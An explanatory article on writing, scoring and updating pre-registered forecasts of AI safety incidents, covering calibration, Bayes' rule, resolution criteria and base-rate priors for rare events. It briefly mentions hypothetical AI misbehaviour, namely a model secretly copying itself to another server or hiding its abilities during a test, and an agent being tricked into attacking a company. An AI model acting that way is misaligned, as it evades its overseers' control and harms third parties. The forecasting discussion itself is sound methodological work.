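# Calibrating and updating pre-registered predictions about AI safety incidents

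## What does it mean for confidence in a prediction to be calibrated?

A pre-registered prediction is one that its author writes down, with a date, a probability and rules for judging it, before anyone knows the outcome. Research groups, AI laboratories and forecasting panels now publish such predictions about AI safety incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes harm or does something its operators did not authorise. The practice borrows from statisticians and weather forecasters, who worked out how to compare stated probabilities with outcomes, and from researchers in medicine and psychology, who began recording their hypotheses before seeing their results.

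A 2026 forecast shows why the borrowing is necessary. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's standing survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked panellists how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate record in forecasting contests) 70%, and the general public 35% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

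A single outcome cannot show whether 62% was a good forecast, because it cannot refute any probability strictly between 0 and 1. If such an event happens in 2040, the experts were on the right side of 50%, but so was anyone who said 51% or 99%. If 2050 passes without one, that is still consistent with their forecast, which gave this outcome a 38% chance. Testing the experts' confidence therefore requires more forecasts and a clear account of what the number means.

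### Probability as a degree of belief

People often misread probabilities. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, describes a survey in which researchers asked pedestrians in five cities to explain "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow". Several people in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three meteorologists in ten expected rain, and a woman in Amsterdam thought it meant the amount of rain that would fall. The panel's 62% is the median of the probabilities its experts gave, but readers could make the first of these mistakes and take it for the share of experts who expect the event.

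A probability can be read as a long-run frequency when the event can be repeated many times, like a coin toss, but the years from 2026 to 2050 will happen only once. For one-off events, Dawid describes personal probability, which is a particular person's degree of belief given the information that person has. The standard way to define it is with a bet. Someone whose probability is 62% regards 62 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Two people with different information can hold different probabilities without either being mistaken.

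Bettors usually state the same belief as odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 62% is odds of 62 to 38, or about 1.6 to 1. The public's 35% is 35 to 65, or about 0.54 to 1. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability again. Odds make the arithmetic much easier when new evidence arrives.

### Calibration and discrimination

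A forecaster's confidence is calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability should happen. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, researchers checked a crowd's forecasts this way. If the forecasts were calibrated, about 20% of those made at 20% would match events that occurred, about 30% of those made at 30% would, and so on.

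The events need not resemble one another. Dawid's version of the test allows a mixture, so an expert's 62% on AI harm can go into the same pile as her 62% on an election. The test also compares forecasts only with outcomes, which spares everyone the question of whether a "true" probability of the event ever existed. This gives the 62% something to answer to: collect the other forecasts of around 62% by the same people, and see whether about 62 in a hundred came true. (Whether skill on elections carries over to AI is a separate question, and a mixed pile cannot answer it.)

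Calibration alone is an easy standard to meet. In a hypothetical case, three forecasters answer the same ten questions, and four of the ten events happen.

| Forecaster | Questions 1–5 (three events happened) | Questions 6–10 (one event happened) | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 40% on each | 40% on each | 40% |
| Ivo | 60% on each | 20% on each | 40% |
| Petra | 90% on each | 50% on each | 70% |

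Ruth is perfectly calibrated because she gave ten events a 40% chance each and four of them happened. But her forecasts don't help readers tell which four to prepare for. Ivo is also calibrated, since three of the five events he put at 60% happened, as did one of the five he put at 20%. He also gave higher probabilities to the half of the list where more events happened. Ruth's forecasts lack this discrimination, which is the degree to which forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Petra ranks the questions exactly as Ivo does, so she discriminates equally well, but her probabilities are far too high.

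Ten forecasts are too few to show whether a real person is calibrated. Even if each of the ten events Ruth put at 40% had exactly a 40% chance of happening, independently of the others, exactly four would happen only about a quarter of the time.

Petra's fault is common in practice. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, the leaders of medical trials gave their own trials an average 72.2% chance of closing on time, but only 13.4% did. They gave an average 59.6% chance of reaching the main scientific goal, and 43.3% reached it. Their forecasts about the scientific goal were still informative. When a randomly chosen trial that reached the goal was compared with one that didn't, the successful trial had the higher forecast about 77% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for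 adverse postoperative outcomes* uses the same measure for surgeons' risk judgements and calls 0.7 (70%) acceptable and 0.8 excellent. A reader who knows about the trial leaders' optimism can correct for it, but no correction would make Ruth's forecasts informative.

Two forecasters can both be calibrated even if one is much more informative. Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, adapts an older example of two weathermen in a place where it rains on 50 days in 100. One gives a 50% chance of rain every day. The other gives 100% on the 50 wet days and 0% on the 50 dry ones. Both are calibrated, but the second is always certain and always right. Masnadi-Shirazi also argues that two calibrated forecasters who make full use of the same data must arrive at the same numbers, so a calibrated forecaster can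 become more informative only by finding a different kind of evidence.

Dawid reaches a similar result by making the calibration test stricter. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50% passes on the full record but fails if a checker looks only at the odd-numbered days, when it always rains. The checker must choose the days using only what the forecaster knew when making each forecast. A forecaster who passes every test of this kind has used the available information properly, and Dawid shows that any two such sets of forecasts, based on the same information, must converge as their number grows without limit. For rare events, convergence would take a very long time, so the theorem is more useful as a standard than as a procedure.

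Forecasters outside meteorology can also do well on both counts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined forecasts that one intelligence unit produced over about six years and found high calibration and discrimination. These forecasts told policy makers about probable future conditions, which is closer to the AI panel's task than predicting tomorrow's rain, but the study had more than 1,500 of them to assess.

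### Revising a probability

If better evidence is what makes a calibrated forecaster informative, there has to be a rule for how far a given piece of evidence should move a probability. Bayes' rule supplies it, and in terms of odds it is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how much more probable the evidence is if the prediction is true than if it is false. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E,

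$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

For example, a surveyor might know that one house in twenty on an estate has a leaking roof, so the prior odds of a leak in any given house are 1 to 19. Damp patches appear on the top-floor ceiling in 80% of houses with a leak and in 10% of houses without one (from condensation, say). A patch is therefore eight times as likely with a leak as without one, a likelihood ratio of 8. This makes the posterior odds 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%. A leak is still less likely than not because few houses have one. A dry ceiling has a likelihood ratio of 20/90, which lowers the probability of a leak from 5% to about 1.2%.

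Counting houses confirms the result. Of 1,000 houses, 50 leak, and 40 of those have a patch. Of the 950 that don't leak, 95 have one. So 40 of the 135 houses with a patch leak, or about 30%. A surveyor who ignored the ceilings and said 5% for every house would, like Ruth, be calibrated but useless. A surveyor who checks the ceilings and says 30% for houses with a patch and 1.2% for the rest is just as well calibrated, and can tell the owners which roofs to inspect.

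The rule also measures how little one outcome can reveal about the panel. If the AI-driven event happens by 2050, the superforecasters will have given that outcome twice the probability the public did (70% against 35%), a likelihood ratio of 2 in the superforecasters' favour. If it does not happen, the ratio is 65 to 30, or about 2.2, in the public's favour. The outcome will hardly distinguish the experts' 62% from the superforecasters' 70%.

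### What pre-registration prevents

Judging forecasters by their record requires an accurate record, which memory does not provide. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes prediction, where new data can prove an idea wrong, from postdiction, where the researcher already has the data and builds an explanation to fit. Hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once it is known, makes the two hard to tell apart, so researchers can sincerely believe they predicted a result that they only explained afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, a scientist predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five outcomes, and afterwards picks the one that improved as the relevant test. If each of five independent measures has a 5% chance of a false positive, a worthless treatment will appear to work 23% of the time.

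Medicine was the first field to act on the problem of researchers choosing a study's main outcome after seeing the results. The US National Institutes of Health opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in February 2000, and researchers now use it to name a trial's main outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large heart-disease trials. They found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which was registered in advance, and in 2 of the 25 published later, all of which were registered. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that registration caused the drop, and approvals of new heart drugs were falling over the same period. But 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so the later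 trials might have looked nearly as successful as the earlier ones if researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

Psychologists followed about a decade later. In *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) count 38 registrations in 2012 and 36,675 by the end of 2019 on the Open Science Framework, a general research registry.

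Researchers who preregister studies usually register a hypothesis and a plan for analysing data. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* points out that the hypothesis fixes what the researcher claims, while the plan fixes how the evidence is produced. A forecaster of AI incidents has no experiment to analyse, so they replace the analysis plan with resolution criteria, the written rules used to resolve a prediction, meaning to decide whether it came true. The forecaster also registers a probability, because nobody could check calibration without one.

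Registering a prediction with a date does not make its wording precise. Bakker and colleagues had pairs of coders read 106 registrations, and the two coders agreed on how many hypotheses a registration contained in only 14% of cases. A structured form with 26 questions left researchers less room to make choices afterwards than a freer format did, but neither format removed that room entirely.

A precise question can still be badly chosen. The institute's panel also forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The company had already released both models, so the directive did not meet the criterion of restricting an initial release. Someone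 who wanted to know whether governments would cut off access to powerful models would learn very little from that "no".

Registration keeps misses from being forgotten only if the forecaster publishes every registered prediction. Nosek and colleagues imagine a laboratory that registers every experiment and gets one positive result in twenty. Even though each experiment was properly registered, the one positive result is probably due to chance, and readers can see this only if the laboratory also reports the other nineteen. The same problem arises when a forecaster registers twenty predictions and discusses only one.

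### Why AI incidents are hard to forecast

Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day against rain that anyone can see, and the physics of the atmosphere doesn't change from year to year. Forecasters of AI incidents have few events to learn from, the systems involved change quickly, and the parties to an incident control the reports about it.

The shortage of events affects which methods researchers choose. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that one expert survey used the Delphi method, a technique for fields with little hard data in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their ratings. The shortage also weakens every test of calibration. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten independent incidents a 2% chance and another gives each a 0.2% chance. The first forecast implies an 82% chance that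 none of them happens, and the second implies 98%. If none happens, the likelihood ratio favors the second forecaster by only 1.2.

Past incidents come from systems that developers have since replaced, and a forecast that runs to 2050 includes an implicit forecast of AI progress. The panel's experts put the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Long-range forecasts may also be unreliable because, according to one expert comment in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, dangerous capabilities emerge as developers scale systems up, which makes them difficult to predict. That is an opinion, but a forecaster who rejects it still has to say which future systems the probability covers.

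Even after the fact, forecasters may not know whether an incident occurred, because the parties involved control what gets reported. The company that runs an AI system usually holds the logs, and an injured customer may have reasons to keep quiet. A prediction can therefore be scored as a miss even though the event happened. The published count of incidents depends on both how often they occur and how often someone discloses them. If the count doubles in a year, there may have been twice as many incidents, or the same number under a stricter disclosure rule.

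## How should a prediction be written so that its outcome can be settled?

A forecaster might predict that "there will be a serious AI agent incident," where an AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as running code or making payments, without a person approving each step. In almost any year, the forecaster could claim that this came true and a critic could deny it. They could disagree about whether an agent deleting a customer's files is serious, or about whether to blame the agent or the fraudster when a fraudster uses an agent to empty bank accounts.

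Good resolution criteria settle these arguments in advance. The following invented prediction, called the example prediction from here on, starts from the same worry:

> In 2027 an AI agent acting outside its authorised scope causes at least $10 million of damage to a third party, publicly confirmed by 30 June 2028.

The table builds the sentence one part at a time and includes the supporting rules that a forecaster would register with it. All the rules and figures are invented.

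| Part | Rule | Dispute it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent does something its operator (the person or company running it) did not permit | Whether a fraudster's own agent counts. It does not, because it did what its operator wanted |
| Severity | One incident does at least $10 million of direct damage to a third party | Whether a brief outage is "serious", and whether a company that wipes its own database counts |
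| Causal role | An accepted source identifies the unauthorised action as a direct cause | Whether the agent "meant" to do harm, and whether a careless supervisor turns the case into human error |
| Time window | The agent acts between 1 January and 31 December 2027 | Whether an incident in 2029 proves the forecaster right |
| Accepted sources | A court, a government agency or the operator confirms the incident publicly by 30 June 2028 | Whether an anonymous leak is enough |
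| Judge | An outsider with no stake in the result, named at registration | Whether forecasters may mark their own work |
| Disputed cases | A second judge decides independently and a third breaks any tie. Anything unproven by the deadline means No | How long the argument can go on |

### The event and its severity

Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, predicted at the end of 2024 that the first real AI safety incident would occur in 2025. He didn't define such an incident, but gave examples, such as a model secretly copying itself to another server or hiding its abilities during a test, and said that probably nobody would get hurt. Users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, then traded on his prediction in *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*. One of them pointed out that a Tesla driving itself into a truck could qualify, but that this had already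 happened, in which case no incident in 2025 could have been the first.

Another trader wrote a replacement, Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025*, which defined each kind of incident separately. A "serious incident" had to involve a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage, and equipment broken during testing did not count. Toews's phrase could have covered both a deadly self-driving accident with a driver present, to which traders gave a 77% chance, and a serious incident directly attributable to an agent pursuing goals that nobody had intended, to which they gave 47%.

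Forecasters can be asked for the wrong number even when the event is well defined. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid AI progress as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute then reported the answers as probabilities. A panellist would answer 50% if certain that the panel would split evenly between two scenarios, but also if they expected everyone to agree and had no idea on which of the two. Only in the second case does the panellist believe that each scenario has a 50% chance of being chosen by the whole panel. The institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers raised the problem.

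A dollar threshold also needs a rule about which losses count. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI went viral in early 2025, technology companies lost something like $1 trillion in market value, and a reader of a comparison of AI-disaster markets asked whether that counted as damage. The comparison's author thought the people who wrote the questions had something more direct in mind, but found two markets whose criteria did not explicitly exclude it. The creator of a 2026 Manifold market about losing control of an AI system explicitly counted "economic harm from market disruptions" towards its $100 million threshold. In the example prediction, direct damage includes stolen money, repairs, compensation and business lost while systems are down, but not falls in share prices.

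The forecaster must also choose whether the threshold applies to a single event or a running total. On Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035*, a trader asked whether occasional deaths caused by a large fleet of self-driving cars would count once they reached 1,000, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. The reply was yes, so a technology that saved lives overall could settle the question as Yes. The example prediction's rule does not add separate losses together, so a hundred losses of $100,000 would not settle it as Yes.

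### What the AI system has to have done

People contribute to most AI incidents, so the AI's causal role is the hardest part of a prediction to write. The creator of the Manifold market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which also accepts 100 deaths, had to consider several awkward cases. One trader asked what would happen if ChatGPT had written the bug in the CrowdStrike software update that crashed computers around the world in July 2024. The creator replied on Manifold that it would be hard to blame the AI if a person had reviewed, edited and submitted the code, but that it would be a clear Yes if people neglected to check on an AI when their contract required it. In another comment, the creator wrote that if terrorists used ChatGPT to build a bomb, the answer would depend on whether it had invented a much more powerful type or repeated what was already in a manual.

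Each of these answers is reasonable, but a trader could hardly have derived them all from a single rule. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, the pseudonymous Scrooge McDuck, who wrote some other AI-disaster markets, was equally unsure how to judge a disease outbreak involving AI. McDuck would be less inclined to call it an AI disaster if there was an obvious human blunder or the laboratory had a poor safety record, and more inclined if AI contributed heavily to the disease's infectiousness. McDuck had not decided how to weigh these factors and asked readers for suggestions.

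Requiring proof of intent does little to help settle a prediction. In the replacement market for 2025, the creator required unambiguous proof that a misaligned agent had acted "maliciously and intentionally". A commenter replied that nothing would meet that standard, and that a No would reflect the judge more than what had happened in the world. The creator explained that official confirmation of the AI's direct involvement would generally be enough, and that proving the incident could not have happened without AI would require too much speculation. The example prediction follows that advice, so its judge does not have to determine what the agent wanted or what would have happened without it.

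Defining the event by what the operator permitted can also exclude serious incidents. If an operator set no limits, its agent could do $50 million of damage without meeting the criteria, because it had no limits to exceed. An agent that an outsider tricks into attacking another company does count, because its operator never permitted the attack.

### When it happened, and who confirmed it

The public may learn of an incident after the date it occurs. The creator of the 2026 loss-of-control market required public documentation by 31 December 2026, the last day of the year it covered. An incident in early January would have almost twelve months to come to light, while one on 30 December would have a day. A trader who expected an incident late in the year would have to lower their probability because it might not be documented in time, a reason unrelated to AI.

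The example prediction covers incidents during 2027 and is settled at the end of June 2028, so an incident has between six and eighteen months to become public. Some companies take longer than that to disclose incidents, but a later settlement date would also delay the forecaster's chance to learn from the result.

The forecaster cannot assume that an official list of incidents will exist. In Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025), 37 users of a forecasting site gave a 58.5% chance that the US government would keep a public list of AI safety incidents on 1 January 2030. Anyone who accepted only that list as a source would have to forecast whether the list will exist as well as whether the incident will happen. The creator of the loss-of-control market instead named several kinds of source, including two independent incident databases, court documents,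 regulatory and financial filings, and major news outlets.

A long list of sources makes it less likely that a real incident is missed, but the sources may contradict one another. The example prediction's short list keeps rumours out but gives the operator some power over the result. If the operator says nothing and no court or agency investigates, the judge has to answer No.

### Who decides

The creator of the Manifold market on Toews's prediction promised to settle it according to Toews's end-of-year review, even if the creator disagreed. One trader objected because many of Toews's earlier verdicts seemed questionable, and offered to bet the market's probability down to 20% if someone fixed this and tightened the criteria. The probability was 48% in one saved copy of the market page and 40% in another. If the trader was right, a good part of that probability came from expecting Toews to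 judge his own prediction leniently.

Toews (2025), in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, marked the prediction wrong. Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude model, acting with considerable autonomy, to hack into organisations, but Toews excluded the case because the hackers had set the goals. He marked five of his ten predictions wrong. One of these said that robotaxis would win a double-digit share of ride-hailing in at least five major US cities. They did so in three, and reached 8% and 6% in two more. Because the prediction set numerical thresholds, he could not grade it generously. He marked as right a prediction of "major progress" on AI systems that build better AI systems, though he conceded that no one had got this to work yet.

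So a forecaster can judge honestly and still benefit from vague wording. The creator of the $1 billion market promised not to bet on it, which removes a financial motive, but the creator's opinions about AI could still influence the judgment. An outside judge is better, provided that the criteria make sense to an outsider. To test this before registering, the forecaster can give two people the draft and a dozen invented incidents, then compare their verdicts. The test is worth doing because Bakker and colleagues' coders often disagreed about how many hypotheses a registration contained.

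Some cases will still be borderline. The creator of the $1 billion market planned to cancel the question for any year that had borderline events and no clear ones. Cancelling spares the judge an arbitrary choice, but it leaves every forecast for that year unscored, whether it was 5% or 70%, and removes the hardest cases from the record. The example prediction counts anything unproven as No, which is harsher but easier to forecast.

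### The export-control ruling of June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds, and the word "initial" determined what would count. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. According to the institute, panellists who expected a late date argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

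Chow (2026) reports in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The survey closed the next day. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To comply, it disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the order gave no details.

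The order clearly existed, since a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described it as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable available). But the institute, which had both written and judged the question, ruled that the order came too late to count.

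That is clearly correct for Fable 5, which was available to the general public. It is more debatable for Mythos 5, which the National Law Review describes as a special release with limited distribution. A forecaster could argue that Mythos 5 had not yet had an initial *public* release. The institute did not distinguish between the two models in its brief explanation. Still, any judge who stretched a criterion because the event was important would set a poor precedent.

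A second test came on 26 June, when OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, this time before general release. But OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request, and The Straits Times described the government's new framework for reviewing models as voluntary (*OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). Kundu (2026) called the same step a "directive" but also wrote that the government had "asked" for it, with officials approving customers case by case (*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*). A judge would need to know whether a request counts as a restriction. The institute had said it would monitor news about GPT-5.6.

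### Strict wording, loose wording and amendments

Strict criteria can force a judge to answer No even though the event that worried everyone has happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* records a slang term, "rulescuck", for someone who loses an otherwise prescient bet on such a technicality. Loose criteria let a judge answer Yes in almost any year. Strict criteria do less harm when measuring calibration, because a forecaster can read them and lower the probability to match, whereas allowing for a generous judge means guessing what the judge will accept. But readers who see only the headline and the No may conclude that nothing happened.

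One remedy is to register a strict and a broad version of a prediction together. For the institute's question, the strict version might require a compulsory government order before release, while the broad version might accept any order or request that limits access, before or after release. The Anthropic order and the GPT-5.6 request would meet only the broad version. For the example prediction, the broad version could drop the $10 million threshold and accept reports from major news organisations.

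Any event that meets the strict version of a prediction also meets the broad one, so the strict version can never be more probable than the broad one. Traders in one thinly traded series of AI-disaster markets broke this rule by putting the chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people at 56% and the chance of one killing at least 1,000 at 55%. The forecaster has to register both versions at the start and publish both results, because otherwise they could choose afterwards which one to treat as the main outcome.

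No wording covers every case, so forecasters also need a way to amend it. Under a clarification added to the Manifold page for the $1 billion market on 6 February 2025, a disaster would count if a human told an AI to cause it without supplying detailed plans or control, but not if the AI had served only as a research assistant. Because the clarification is dated, readers can see which forecasts came before it. A careful forecaster would also keep the old wording visible, explain the change and state a new probability, since the old one was for a slightly different question.

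A question must not be amended once someone knows of an event that the old and new wordings would treat differently. If the institute now extended its question to cover models already on the market, it would change a No to a Yes after learning the outcome. It could instead register a new question that excludes the June order and collect new forecasts. The creator of the replacement market for 2025 did something similar when a commenter brought up a man who had used ChatGPT to plan an explosion outside a Trump hotel. The creator agreed that this could be an AI safety incident, although it fitted none of the existing categories, and added a category for "another" deadly crime planned with a language model, which excluded the hotel explosion.

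## Where does the first probability come from when the event has hardly ever happened?

Bayes' rule revises a probability but does not supply the first one. The surveyor in the damp-ceiling example could count the leaking roofs on the estate and start from one house in twenty. A forecaster who counts past AI incidents of a particular kind may find none.

Suppose no incident met the example prediction's criteria in the three years from 2024 to 2026 (this count, like the prediction, is invented). The forecaster's estimate of the probability of at least one such incident in 2027 depends on the method.

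| Method | What it assumes | Probability for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | The next year will match the past average exactly | 0% |
| Poisson rate with Jeffreys prior | Incidents have a constant but unknown yearly rate, and low rates get extra weight | 13.4% |
| Laplace's rule, by year | Each year has the same unknown chance, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand | 20% |
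| Laplace's rule, by month | The same, but for each month | 24.5% |
| 95% upper bound ("rule of three") | The rate is as high as three quiet years plausibly allow | about 63% |

Nobody should register the 0%. Zero odds stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them, so no later evidence could ever raise the forecast.

### Laplace's rule and the choice of time unit

Pierre-Simon Laplace avoided an estimate of zero with a rule that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If an event happened in S of n trials, the rule puts its probability in the next trial at (S + 1)/(n + 2). If each year counts as a trial and three years have passed without an incident, the probability of one next year is 1/5, or 20%.

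Counting the same period as 36 months ought to make no difference, but it does. The chance of an incident in the next month is 1/38. If that month is quiet, the chance in the following one is 1/39, and so on. The chance that all twelve months are quiet is

$$\frac{37}{38} \times \frac{38}{39} \times \cdots \times \frac{48}{49} = \frac{37}{49}$$

or 75.5%, which leaves 24.5% for at least one incident.

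The discrepancy comes from what the rule assumes before any data arrive, as Sevilla and Erdil explain in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022). The rule treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. A forecaster who counts in years therefore gives the first year a 50% chance of an incident. One who counts in months gives the first month 50%, which works out at 92% for the first year. The two start from very different beliefs, probably without noticing. As the time units shrink, the answer for 2027 rises towards 25%, and Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit when the record contains no incidents.

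### Working with a rate

The Poisson model does without trials. Incidents happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ per year, so the chance of none in t years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The forecaster doesn't know λ and has to spread belief over its possible values. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, weights each value in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, and it leads to the same answer in months as in years. Three quiet years multiply each weight by $e^{-3\lambda}$, which shifts belief towards low rates. Averaging the chance of a fourth quiet year over the new weights gives

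$$P(\text{none in 2027}) = \frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda}\,\lambda^{-1/2} e^{-3\lambda}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty \lambda^{-1/2} e^{-3\lambda}\,d\lambda} = \left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^{1/2} \approx 86.6\%$$

and so 13.4% for at least one incident.

This result fits a more general formula. After S events in T years, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

$$1 - \left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{S+a}$$

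where a is the number of imaginary events that the forecaster adds to the record. Adding none gives 0% for the example, a result that Sevilla and Erdil call absurd. They add one, which gives 25%. The Jeffreys prior amounts to adding half an event.

When the record is empty, the estimate depends heavily on the fraction of an event that the method adds to it. Real events soon matter more. One qualifying incident in the three years would have raised the Jeffreys estimate to 35%, so counting or excluding a single disputed case can change the forecast more than choosing between Jeffreys and Laplace. The methods' estimates get closer as the record grows. Using the last three great earthquakes in Chile, Sevilla and Erdil put the chance of another before 2030 at 62%, while Laplace's rule by month gave 76%. With fourteen earthquakes going back to 1906, their method gave 56% and Laplace's rule by year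 gave 60.5%.

### The rule of three

The 63% in the table is an upper bound rather than a best estimate. It uses the highest yearly rate at which three quiet years would not be surprising. After T years with no events, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/T, which here is one incident a year. At that rate, the chance of three quiet years is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, and the chance of at least one incident in 2027 is $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 63%.

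A forecaster shouldn't register 63%, because it comes from the highest rate that is hard to rule out, and most of the plausible rates are lower. But the bound does show that three quiet years don't prove agents safe, since the same record is compatible with a better-than-even chance of an incident next year.

### Is 13.4% too high?

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. The paper points out that someone applying the rule in 1950, the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons, would have given nuclear war a 50% chance within the year. The rule leaves out the good reasons people already had to think war was less likely than that.

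The same criticism applies to the Jeffreys prior, which performs badly on short records. After agents had been in use for one month without a $10 million incident, it would have given a 72% chance of one in the following year. Both methods also imply that an incident is certain to happen eventually. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024) calls this kind of consequence of Laplace's rule apparently counterintuitive. This implication matters little for a one-year forecast, but a forecaster who suspects that an event is impossible has to account for that separately.

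*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* proposes replacing the opening 50% with a first-year probability taken from comparable cases or, failing that, from common sense. If that probability is 1 in 50, it falls to 1 in 53, or 1.9%, after three years without an incident. The drop is small because a forecaster who expected an incident once in fifty years learns little from three years without one.

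The gap between 13.4% and 1.9% comes entirely from what the forecaster believed before 2024. From here on, the example prediction starts at 13.4%, which suits a forecaster who has only the empty record to go on. A forecaster with a good set of comparable cases should use those instead.

### Which past cases to count

A reference class is a set of comparable cases, and the example allows several. The narrowest contains only incidents that meet all the criteria, and it is empty. A broader one contains every unauthorised agent action that cost someone money. It has members, but the forecaster then needs to know what share of them reach $10 million. A third contains losses caused by employees who exceed their authority. Those records go back decades, but an employee can't repeat the same mistake across a thousand accounts in a minute, as an agent could.

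Narrowing a reference class removes cases that differ from the event in question, but it can leave too few to estimate a probability. No formula determines how narrow the class should be. A forecaster can at least calculate the probability from two or three classes, register all the results, and say which one the forecast uses, so that readers know when the classes give results as different as 2%, 13% and 30%.

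The forecaster also has to choose when the observation period starts. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* advises starting it when the event became markedly more likely, and averaging over several dates if none stands out. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance of the event in the next year is 29% after one year without it, 13.4% after three and 7.4% after six. Forecasters often start at the first known event because they don't know how far back the records are reliable. In that case, Sevilla and Erdil recommend leaving the first event out of the count, since the forecaster chose the period to include it.

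### Exposure instead of calendar time

Three calendar years are a poor measure of experience if most of the use came in the last one. Suppose the hours that agents work double every year (another invented figure). If 2024 counts as one unit of use, the three years contain 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units, and 2027 alone will contain 8. Putting 7 and 8 into the Jeffreys formula in place of 3 and 1 gives

$$1 - \left(\frac{7}{15}\right)^{1/2} \approx 31.7\%$$

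The estimate has more than doubled even though no agent has become more dangerous.

The risk per hour may change as well. If developers halved it every year, the two trends would cancel out and the answer would return to 13.4%. A forecaster who uses calendar time is therefore assuming, whether they realise it or not, that safety improves exactly as fast as use grows. (It could also get worse, for instance if companies let agents make larger payments.)

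Epidemiologists call the opportunity for harm "exposure". *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI by wording each question in the form "Among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" The example might become "Among AI agents with permission to change other companies' systems, how many cause at least $10 million of unauthorised damage per year?" This wording shows what the forecaster would have to count. In measuring exposure, hours spent summarising emails probably matter much less than hours with access to live systems.

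Public figures for that kind of use rarely exist. Mengesha and colleagues suggest measuring exposure directly where possible, then combining partial sources, then asking experts for a range. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate. A forecaster who has to state a probability can use calendar time instead and state the assumption about growth next to it.

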